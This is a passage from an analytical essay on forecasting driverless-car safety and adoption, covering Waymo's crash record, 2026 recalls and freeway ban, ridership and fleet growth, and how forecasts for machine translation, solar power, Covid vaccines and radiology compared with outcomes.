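With a = 2 and families of 100, the car meets unseen situations a tenth as often at every mileage. But the slope is the same, so the next tenfold reduction still takes 100 times the miles. The slope changes only if the family size m grows as the software gains experience. If m grows in proportion to n, the exponent doubles.

| Value of a | Increase in miles for a tenfold gain, families of fixed size | Increase in miles for a tenfold gain, families that grow with the miles |
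|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 times | 6 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 32 times |
| 1.2 | 1 million times | 1,000 times |

Many forecasts differed mainly because forecasters disagreed about whether fixing one rare problem helps with others. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that it does not, because the world varies in so many ways at once that each rare problem is different in kind. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* adds that events this rare will probably be missing from the training data. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* takes a middle position. Most recorded driving is ordinary, so collecting more of it brings diminishing returns, and the company instead trains its system on particular weaknesses.

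Better sensors can also help with many situations at once. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can detect a solid object in the lane, such as a sofa, even if the software cannot identify it.

Waymo's expansion is some evidence that a fix for one situation also helps in others. In 2026 the company opened in ten more metropolitan areas, each with streets and habits that were new to its cars. This would have been much harder if every lesson applied to only one situation. Outsiders can't estimate m from the expansion because they don't know how much testing each city needed.

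### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas. Waymo reports that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury, and 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused. The table gives the rates of crashes causing any injury.

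| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human rates come from police crash reports and state estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighborhoods where the cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, people never report to the police. They don't make this correction for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer.

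Waymo's rate of injury crashes is nearly the same in Phoenix and San Francisco, while the rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco. The estimated reduction is 71 percent in Phoenix and 90 percent in San Francisco almost entirely because the estimates for human drivers differ, so any error in those estimates also makes the reported reduction wrong.

The 95 percent figure is based on very few events: Waymo had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks it as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If two serious crashes were missing from the count, the reduction would be about 91 percent, which is still too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

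The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. It reviewed reports of 736 driverless-car crashes between 2021 and 2024 and kept only those that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own.

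The results varied more by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. The 35 percent does not contradict Waymo's figure of 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, because IIHS also counted many crashes without injuries. Any single number for Waymo's safety therefore depends heavily on the city and the type of crash counted. IIHS also warns that the federal data are too poor for continuous monitoring, because companies must report their crashes but not their miles. Only Waymo publishes its miles, so nobody can calculate rates for its competitors.

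TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. An attentive, sober driver would be a harder standard. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. This answer is reasonable for a regulator who wants fewer injuries, but less so for a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi.

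Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have further reservations because the cars use only mapped city roads and catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles for a reliable result. Its fleet probably passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but RAND's 275-million-mile threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

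An average can also hide who is harmed and how. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical country where switching entirely to driverless cars cuts road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would consider those cars safe. The example is deliberately extreme, but it explains why regulators act on one repeated kind of failure even when total deaths are low.

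Waymo's record is strong evidence against the most pessimistic models of rare situations. With the starting values in Perrone's main example and an exponent of 0.5, a fleet would cause about 120 deaths per 100 million miles after driving 271 million miles. Waymo had about one crash per 100 million miles involving a death or a serious injury. Perrone also mentions a starting failure rate 100 times lower, which would give about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the human rate. His exponent may therefore be right, but a company that limits its service area and tests with safety drivers starts driverless operation with a far lower failure rate than his main example assumes.

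### The tail in 2025 and 2026

During the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, which spread from late morning until nightfall, Waymo's cars blocked intersections while they waited for remote staff. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as California law requires, but it sometimes requests confirmation. Waymo said in an explanation quoted by Brooks that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company paused service in the area as the outage continued.

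The software had a correct rule for dark traffic lights, but many cars met them at the same time. If the 7,000 crossings took place over eight hours, they averaged about 15 a minute. A few dozen people could probably have handled that many requests if they had arrived evenly. The model of the tail assumes that rare situations arrive independently, one car at a time. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) had warned that weather, public events or location can make rare situations happen together, so a company can't count on having time to fix a fault while the losses are small.

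Construction zones caused more lasting trouble. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past ramp-closure signs and into closed freeway work zones. The company stopped freeway trips, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because the software had repeatedly failed to recognize the closures, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo later resumed freeway service.

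The problem came back in the fall. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's cars had eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision or an injury. In early November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

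These incidents led to California's freeway ban, which took effect on November 11. The Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment despite earlier corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents." The department wants evidence that the cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction, and it has set no date for doing so.

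At the end of November, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other was issued because cars had not stayed stopped when police officers signaled to them by hand. A software update had already fixed the hand-signal problem, but the only remedy so far for the closed lanes was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo had responded in the same way to a recall over flooded roads earlier in the year.

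These incidents test the assumption that engineers fix each situation once a car has met it. Construction zones are common, and Waymo knew about the problem by May, yet a recall in June did not prevent eleven more incidents in the fall. One explanation is that "construction zone" covers hundreds of arrangements of cones, signs and trucks, each a separate rare situation, and the June fix covered only some of them. The fix may also have worked poorly. Under either explanation, a pessimist could fairly say that the tail was longer than Waymo had thought.

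The incidents happened on freeways and involved no collisions, so they do not contradict Waymo's crash comparison, which leaves out freeways and counts only crashes. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week in spring 2026, so eleven incidents in 40 days is roughly one per 2 million miles of all driving. The rate per freeway mile must have been higher, but Waymo has not published its freeway miles.

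A growing fleet also produces more bad news even as it improves. In the model with a = 2, the number of different problems the fleet has met grows with the square root of its total miles. If total miles quadruple every year, the number of new problems doubles every year while the number of new problems per mile halves. Someone who follows the headlines will see twice as many strange failures as the year before and may conclude the cars are getting worse. The useful figures are failures per mile and the share of failures that are repeats. In 2026 failures per mile were low, but repeated failures in construction zones were a good reason to expect slower expansion on freeways.

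### Does remote assistance solve the tail?

Remote staff can advise a driverless car, but some problems need a person at the car. Brooks describes an app called Honk that Waymo uses to pay people around $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger left open, and that tow-truck drivers use to find stranded cars. Waymo says that remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to grow safely, and that an outside audit found the program follows industry best practice.

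When a car can detect that it needs help, remote assistance turns rare situations into a small labor cost. Suppose each of the 70 people on duty costs $40 an hour, or $2,800 in total. At 4 million miles a week the fleet covers about 24,000 miles an hour, so the staff cost about 12 cents a mile. A taxi driver who earns $25 an hour and averages 15 miles an hour costs about $1.67 a mile. The wages are guesses and the estimate leaves out roadside help, cleaning and charging, but remote staff would have to cost more than ten times as much to match the cost of drivers.

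Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis make a profit. That rate would matter most if it stopped falling as the fleet grew. If requests for help became rarer as the model predicts for a = 2, and total miles quadrupled every year, Waymo would need twice as many remote workers each year, but their cost per mile would halve. Power cuts and storms are harder to plan for, because a company that staffs for an average day will have too few people when cars across a whole city need help at once.

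Remote staff can help a car only when its software requests help. A person looking at a row of cones across a ramp would have known at once that it was closed, but Waymo's software had not recognized the closures, so it probably had no reason to send a request. Engineers can make the software send requests more often, which catches more of these mistakes but requires more labor and leaves more cars waiting in the road. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo instead gave its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This shortens the queue for remote staff but leaves the software to determine without human help whether it is safe to go.

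## How fast a working service spreads

By 2025 Waymo had shown that a driverless taxi service could work, and forecasters turned to how fast it would grow. Mark Delaney, an analyst at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, wrote that year that investors should look at the pace of growth "rather than if the technology works." Pace should be easier to forecast, because a running service produces new data every month. But because growth compounds, forecasters who extrapolate from different periods of the same record can reach very different predictions.

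### One million rides a week

Waymo's customers took about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 100,000 that August, as Mathews (2024) reported in *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* gives 250,000 for April 2025 and 500,000 for late March 2026. The usual way to summarize such growth is a doubling time:

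doubling time = months elapsed × log 2 / log(last figure / first figure)

Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold from May 2024 to March 2026, doubling about every 6.6 months. At that rate, they would double again to one million around the middle of October 2026. Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (December 2025) gave a slightly later target of one million rides a week by the end of 2026.

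No announcement came in October, and in mid-November Waymo was still reporting more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

| Date | Paid rides a week | Doubling time since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 6 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |
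| November 2026 | More than 500,000 | Unknown |

Growth slowed steadily, which the 6.6-month average did not show. A forecast based only on the last interval before March 2026 would have predicted a million rides around February 2027, four months later than one based on the average.

Waymo's silence since March also suggests that it has not passed 750,000 a week, because companies like to announce round numbers. Its parent, Alphabet, gave no weekly figure on its earnings calls in July or October. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that the number in late November was between 550,000 and 700,000. It expects Alphabet to report about 650,000 early in 2027 and gives only a 10 percent chance of more than 880,000, so Waymo will very probably miss its target.

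### A check from California

Waymo chooses when to publish its milestones, but it has to report its California rides to the state's Public Utilities Commission every quarter. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* uses these reports to show that passengers traveled less than half a million driverless miles a month until mid-2024 and nearly five million a month by September 2025.

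Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports another year of data. Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50 percent more than a year earlier, a doubling time of about 20 months. The weekly rate was only 8 percent higher than in April.

The two sets of figures are consistent. California's 330,400 weekly rides in April were about two thirds of the 500,000 that Waymo had just announced nationally, and a third is a plausible share for Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and the other cities. If California still had two thirds of the rides in September, the national total was about 540,000. The total was probably somewhat higher, because most of the newly opened cities are in other states and California's share has probably fallen.

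FutureSearch relied partly on Waymo's weekly miles, which rose from 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November. But miles are a poor measure of rides. In California, Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides. The share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. The lower half of FutureSearch's range therefore seems more likely.

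### What slowed the growth

The most visible cause was the suspension of freeway trips from May to late July. Weekly rides in California averaged about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September as freeway trips resumed. A second suspension in November, along with recalls and storms in the Bay Area, will have reduced rides again.

The freeway suspensions cannot explain all of the slowdown, because Hubbard's newsletter found that growth in California was already slowing in the first quarter of 2026, before the first suspension.

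The size of the fleet set another limit. Waymo had 3,871 cars in June and 4,488 in November, an increase of 16 percent in five months. At that pace, the fleet would take almost two years to double. In the spring of 2025, with roughly 1,500 cars, Waymo gave about 24 rides per car per day. At that rate, a million rides a week would need about 6,000 cars.

The cars were also less busy than before. If Waymo gave 600,000 rides a week in November, each car averaged 19 a day. Hubbard suggests several reasons for the extra empty miles. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, Waymo may have been using cars to prepare new territory, and the partial return of freeway service may have left cars badly distributed. The state's data don't show which of these reasons apply. A shortage of cars calls for a different forecast than a shortage of riders, because a company with enough money can buy more cars.

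### Vehicle orders and vehicles

In 2018 Waymo arranged to buy up to 20,000 Jaguar I-Pace cars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. It expected Jaguar to build the 20,000 in the first two years of production and said those cars could provide about a million trips a day. In November 2026 Waymo had 4,488 cars, about one eighteenth of the 82,000 maximum, and was giving roughly a million trips every 10 to 14 days.

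"Up to" meant that Waymo had only an option. The trip figure also assumed 50 rides per car per day, more than twice what its cars have achieved since. A forecaster could have questioned that assumption in 2018 without knowing anything about the software. Fifty rides a day is one every 29 minutes around the clock, including the time for charging, cleaning and driving to the next passenger.

Waymo's later plans have been more accurate than the 2018 plans. CBT News' *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026* reported in 2025 that the fleet would grow from 1,500 to 3,500. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in February 2026 and passed 3,500 by June. It looks likely to miss its target of a million rides a week, but to reach more than half of it. Companies can base targets on a service's own record once it is running, and no such record existed for the 2018 plans.

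The current plan is more ambitious. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo intends to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and will pay for them partly with $5 billion of new debt. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) gives an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo had 4,488 cars in late November, so reaching the interim goal would take almost 600 new cars a week, about as many as it had added in the previous five months. It will probably miss that goal, although some cars may already be waiting in depots and a new Hyundai model is due to join the fleet in December.

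### Doubling or tripling

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs LEAP, a panel of more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists who forecast the future of AI. Sixty superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, also take part. In 2025 FRI asked participants what percentage of US ride-hailing trips would be in self-driving cars of Level 4 or above in 2027 and in 2030, and told them that the share in the last quarter of 2024 was 0.27 percent.

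The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3 percent. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, forecast 2.2 percent for 2027 and 17.3 percent for 2030. He explains his reasoning in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Mayland first checked the question's wording, including what counts as ride-hailing, whether SAE was likely to redefine Level 4, and whether FRI would calculate the answer in the same way as the baseline, which covered only Waymo. He then read about Waymo's history and how other technologies had spread, and concluded that driverless taxis were near the start of a steep rise. Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis suggested a doubling every year. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. It might be too low if regulators were lenient and Elon Musk turned many existing Teslas into driverless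 taxis, or too high if an accident caused regulators to crack down.

His numbers are repeated doublings of 0.27 percent. Three doublings give 2.2 percent, and six give 17.3 percent. The experts' median happens to equal three triplings, since 0.27 × 27 is 7.3. Few of the experts may have reasoned this way, but tripling was a natural guess in 2025, when Waymo more than tripled its yearly rides. A forecaster who extended the fivefold growth from May 2024 to April 2025 would have predicted that driverless cars would provide a third of all American ride-hailing trips by 2027.

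Mayland thinks the experts tied their forecasts for the spread of driverless cars too closely to progress in AI. He compares AI capability to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because a company still has to go from city to city and deal with each one's rules.

### Where the share stands now

FRI's baseline allows a rough estimate of the driverless share in November 2026. Waymo gave about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024, halfway between 100,000 in August and the 200,000 that Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates for early 2025. If it now gives 550,000 to 700,000 a week, its rides have grown by a factor of 3.7 to 4.7. Its share would then be 1.0 to 1.3 percent if the whole market stayed the same size, or 0.8 to 1.0 percent if the market grew by 10 percent a year. Other companies give too few driverless rides to change these shares much.

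The share is therefore about 1 percent. Doubling every year would have given 1.1 percent by the end of 2026, and tripling 2.4 percent, so Mayland's forecast is on course and the experts' median is not. Even if Waymo has its 20,000 cars at the end of 2027 and each gives 20 rides a day, that is 2.8 million rides a week, or about 5 percent of the late-2024 market. The 2027 average would be lower. Only a much larger contribution from Tesla or another rival could bring that average up to 7.3 percent.

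Local shares can also differ greatly from the national average. Donnelly, in *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California*, puts Uber's and Lyft's combined trips in the state at 25 to 27 million a month. Waymo's 1.5 million trips in September were therefore between 5 and 6 percent of California's ride-hailing, about five times its national share.

### S-curves

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The standard formula for this S-shaped path is the logistic curve:

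share in year t = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling that the share approaches, m is the year in which the share reaches half of L, and k sets the speed. While the share is far below L, it grows almost exponentially, doubling about every 0.69/k years. The growth rate then falls in proportion to the fraction of L already reached.

The early part of an adoption curve gives almost no information about where it will level off. The table compares unlimited doubling with two S-curves, all starting from 0.27 percent in late 2024 and a doubling time of one year.

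| End of | Unlimited doubling | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2026 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 2027 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 2030 | 17% | 15% | 9% |
| 2034 | Impossible | 74% | 19% |

Nobody could distinguish these paths using data collected before 2028, although by 2034 one S-curve is four times as high as the other. Mayland expects driverless cars to take nearly the whole market eventually, so by his own reasoning his 2030 figure should be slightly below 17.3 percent.

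How widely robotaxis can spread depends largely on price. Goldman Sachs estimated the driving costs of a robotaxi at $3.13 a mile and expected them to fall below $1 by 2030 and to 58 cents by 2040. An average ride-hailing trip costs the passenger more than $2 a mile, and owning a car costs at most a little over $1 a mile. At $1.50 a mile, robotaxis could take over ride-hailing but would give few families a reason to sell their car.

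A low ceiling could explain the slowdown in California. If growth without a ceiling were still a doubling every year, growth of 50 percent would mean that Waymo had already filled about 40 percent of its market there, which implies a ceiling of about 13 percent of ride-hailing trips. The ceiling might be that low in the neighborhoods Waymo served in 2026, at the prices it charged. But Waymo can raise it by opening new areas. The territory in its California filings grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298 in the third quarter, though it will open that territory only gradually.

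### Why one flat year matters so much

Under exponential growth, a year without growth divides the forecast for every later year by the annual growth factor. If the share otherwise doubles every year, one flat year cuts Mayland's forecast for 2030 from 17.3 percent to 8.6. Had he expected the same rise in equal yearly steps of 2.8 points, a flat year would have cut it only to 14.4.

The faster the growth a forecast assumes, the more a flat year lowers it. One flat year would reduce the experts' forecast for 2027 from 7.3 percent to 2.4 percent, almost the same as Mayland's. Waymo's California rides grew by only 8 percent from April to September 2026, so much of that flat year has already happened.

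If the number of driverless cars stays flat for one year and then grows at its old rate, it reaches every later milestone one year late. A forecaster who cuts the predicted 2030 share from 17 percent to 9 percent may therefore only have moved the whole curve back by a year.

A forecaster has to decide whether growth has paused or permanently slowed. Starting from 1.1 percent at the end of 2026, yearly doubling gives 17 percent in 2030, a flat 2027 followed by yearly doubling gives 9 percent, and steady growth of 50 percent a year gives 5.5 percent. The jump in rides after the freeways reopened suggests a pause, but the slowdown before the first freeway suspension and the slow growth of the fleet suggest a lasting slowdown. If Waymo comes close to 20,000 cars in 2027, a pause will be the better explanation.

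### Goldman Sachs in both directions

In 2022, Goldman Sachs expected Level 4 cars to make up about 3.5 percent of global new car sales in 2030. A later report cut this to about 2.5 percent and lowered the forecast for Level 3 cars, which let the driver look away in some conditions, from 12 percent to 10. But the same report raised the 2027 forecast for Level 2 cars from 24 percent of sales to 30.

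If sales are doubling every year around 2030, cutting the Level 4 forecast by more than a quarter, from 3.5 percent to 2.5, amounts to a delay of only about six months.

In 2025 Goldman Sachs forecast that the number of American robotaxis would grow from about 1,500 to 35,000 in 2030, when they would have roughly 8 percent of the ride-hailing market. The report is more confident than the earlier one, but it does not show that the bank raised any particular number, because it counts American taxis and the earlier report counted cars sold worldwide. The 2025 forecast implies growth of 90 percent a year, which would have produced at most about 4,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026, but Waymo alone had more than that in November.

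Goldman Sachs was far too pessimistic about how many cars one remote worker could look after. In 2025 it assumed three, and expected this to rise to 10 in 2030 and 35 in 2040. Waymo already had 43 cars per remote worker in February 2026. Even if only half of them were driving at the time, that was twice the number Goldman Sachs expected for 2030.

### Fifty cities

In the summer of 2026, Brooks declared his 50-city forecast settled eighteen months early, saying that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He expected Waymo to go from five major cities to ten during 2026. He could not see how it would then grow fivefold in 2027, and he had not heard the company say it would try.

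Waymo then reached 15 metropolitan areas by November. To prove Brooks's forecast wrong, it would need to multiply that number by a little over three in 2027, about what it did in 2026. By that measure, the forecast is less safe than when he settled it, but the number of cities grew much faster than the service did.

| | February 2026 | November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan areas | 6 | 15 | 150% |
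| Cars | About 3,000 | 4,488 | 50% |
| Paid rides a week | More than 400,000 | 550,000–700,000 (estimate) | Up to 75% |

The February figures for rides and areas come from Waymo (2026). The average area had about 500 cars in February and 300 in November. A company can add cities quickly for a while by putting fewer cars in each, and a forecaster who counts only cities will overestimate how widely people use the service.

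If Waymo has 20,000 cars at the end of 2027, it could put 400 in each of 50 areas, so Brooks could be wrong. But it would have to open 35 more areas in thirteen months, after opening ten in the first eleven months of 2026, and it is putting some of its effort into London, Tokyo, Singapore and Canada, which do not count toward the 50. Brooks will probably be right about 2028.

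## Whether other technologies show the same pattern

Most forecasts made in the 2010s predicted driverless cars too early, and many made after the missed deadlines predicted them too late. Machine translation, solar power, Covid-19 vaccines, radiology and rockets differ from driverless cars, and from one another, in who paid for them, how much harm a failure can do and how they are made. Of these five, only machine translation had forecasts that went from too optimistic to too pessimistic in the same way. Five chosen cases cannot show how common any pattern is, so the larger collections of old forecasts that researchers have scored for accuracy are also relevant.

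### Machine translation, 1954 to 2016

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and its makers had picked sentences it could handle. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in five years, perhaps three.

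US government agencies wanted to read Soviet science and had spent about $20 million on machine translation by the mid-1960s. As early as 1960, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, using the sentence "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know that a box fits in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel thought nobody could give a computer all such knowledge. His argument concerned a long tail of ambiguities, each rare but together common in ordinary text.

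In 1966 ALPAC, a committee the agencies had appointed to review the field, concluded that there was no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. It found no shortage of human translators, and found that correcting the machine's output cost more than translating by hand. The committee also pointed out that the output of 1960s systems was harder to read than the sentences of 1954. This was because the programs now had to translate ordinary texts that nobody had selected for them, not because they had become worse.

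US funding for machine translation mostly stopped for more than a decade, although the committee had recommended continued research on language and computers. The committee's judgment was sound for translations fit to publish but too pessimistic for rough ones. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were already reading rough machine translations from Russian when the report appeared. The US Air Force adopted a system for the same purpose in 1970, and Canada began translating its weather bulletins automatically in 1977. Google opened its free translation service in 2006, and by 2016 more than 500 million people used it.

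Dostert was too optimistic by about eleven years if he meant rough translations of technical papers in routine military use, and by almost fifty if he meant a tool for the public. The committee's pessimism is harder to judge because it helped cause the delay it predicted. More money might have helped only a little, though, because the methods that eventually worked needed fast computers and huge collections of translated text, neither of which existed in 1966.

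### Solar power

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes projections every year. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, and the agency's main scenario had this rising to 244 gigawatts in 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, fourteen years early, and installed about 600 gigawatts in 2024 alone.

The 2009 scenario implied average growth of 12 percent a year, but actual growth to 2016 was about 40 percent. It also implied that the world would add an average of 10 or 11 gigawatts a year, but the world added about 17 in 2010. Later projections started from the higher total but again assumed that yearly installations would stay roughly level, so the agency kept raising its numbers and the outcomes kept exceeding them. This pattern gives a positive b in the regression of errors on revisions, which means underreaction. The forecasts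 did not swing back and forth in response to accidents or demonstrations.

The IEA says its scenarios show where existing and announced policies would lead and are not predictions. This explains part of the gap, because governments kept adding new support. But many readers used the scenarios as forecasts, and after several years of growing support, a forecaster could have expected more.

Underestimates of solar growth also led to underestimates of how fast prices would fall. Wright's law, a regularity that engineers first noticed in aircraft production, relates the cost of a product to the total number ever made:

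cost = A × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Here A is the cost of the first unit, and w determines how much the cost falls with each doubling of production. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* finds that batteries became 28 percent cheaper with every doubling while production grew by 60 percent a year. At these rates, batteries get 20 percent cheaper every year and cost about 11 percent of the original price after ten years. A forecaster who used the same law but expected production to grow by only 10 percent a year would predict 64 percent of the original price. That high predicted price then makes the low sales forecast look reasonable.

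Expert forecasts put the price of batteries for electric trucks at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but according to the same paper, prices reached that level in 2024. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* finds that energy models have generally made the same two errors, underestimating the growth of renewable power and overestimating its cost. Forecasters were slow to correct this, and *Clean technology cost projections* finds that many recent projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

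### Covid-19 vaccines

In the spring of 2020, Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious-disease expert, estimated that a vaccine would take at least 12 to 18 months. Many commentators thought this too hopeful. An expert quoted in *Why a coronavirus vaccine could take way longer than a year* (Akpan 2020) said such a timeline would be "absolutely unprecedented." *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?* (Thompson 2020) called Fauci's forecast rosy, because no entirely new vaccine had ever taken less than four years. BioPharma Dive reported that Geoffrey Porges, an investment bank analyst, expected a vaccine to be widely available in two to three years.

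The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine on December 11, 2020. By April 19, 2021, every state had opened vaccination to all adults. The table compares these events with the forecasts that are precise enough to check.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters at Good Judgment, May 2020 | 9% chance of enough US doses for 25 million people by March 31, 2021; 34% by the end of September | Early February 2021 |
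| 28 vaccine experts, June–July 2020 | Available to the general public in September–October 2021 | April 2021 |
| Crowd on a forecasting website | 10 million people vaccinated by September 2021 | January 30, 2021 |

The Good Judgment figures come from BloombergQuint's *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say*, and the website crowd's come from Metaculus' *When will a vaccine targeted at the 2019 novel coronavirus*. The crowd put only a 25 percent chance on a date before March 2021. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the experts, who had worked on vaccines for a median of 25 years. The same team also put the questions to about 2,000 members of the public. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the median American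 expected general availability in August 2021, which was slightly closer to the truth than the experts were.

Opinion then moved quickly in the right direction. According to UnHerd, Good Judgment's forecasters gave large-scale vaccine distribution by April 2021 a 5 percent chance at one point in May, 70 percent in September and 98 percent in December. A consistent forecaster who starts at 5 percent can reach 70 percent at most about one time in 14, because otherwise the average later forecast would be above 5 percent. So either the summer's news was unusually good or the first forecast was too low. The UnHerd writer, a forecaster who had expected an early vaccine, makes a good case that it was too low. In the spring, people already knew that most patients cleared the virus, that it mutated slowly, that companies were running trial phases in parallel and that funding was at a record level.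 The writer suggests that forecasters relied too much on the history of vaccines in ordinary times and on experts who were trying to manage expectations.

The number of vaccines under development also mattered. The experts in the 2020 survey put a 40 percent chance on the first large trial failing, and three vaccines had already reached the last phase of testing. If each had an independent 40 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three would fail was only 6 percent. Their chances were not independent, because the leading candidates mostly targeted the same protein on the virus, but one failure would still have been weak evidence about the rest. Similarly, Cruise's closure was one company's failure and does not show that its whole field failed.

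### Radiology

In the fall of 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that neural networks would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. Over the previous four years, neural networks had become much better at recognizing objects in photographs.

American hospitals offered 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a record. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists that year, 55 percent more than in 2016, and its radiology department had more than 250 AI models. By then the FDA had authorized more than 900 AI tools for radiology. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had been thinking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but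 not the direction.

Hinton's forecast about AI's ability to read scans has held up better than the conclusion he drew from it about jobs. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 percent more cancers than standard screening and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, but radiologists still read the scans.

Better image analysis may not reduce the number of radiologists. Many of the authorized tools look for a single condition, while a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong. Radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. If reading scans takes 40 percent of their time and AI halves that, the work per patient falls by 20 percent. If faster service then leads doctors to order 25 percent more scans, and radiologists' other work grows in proportion, the total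 workload returns to its original level.

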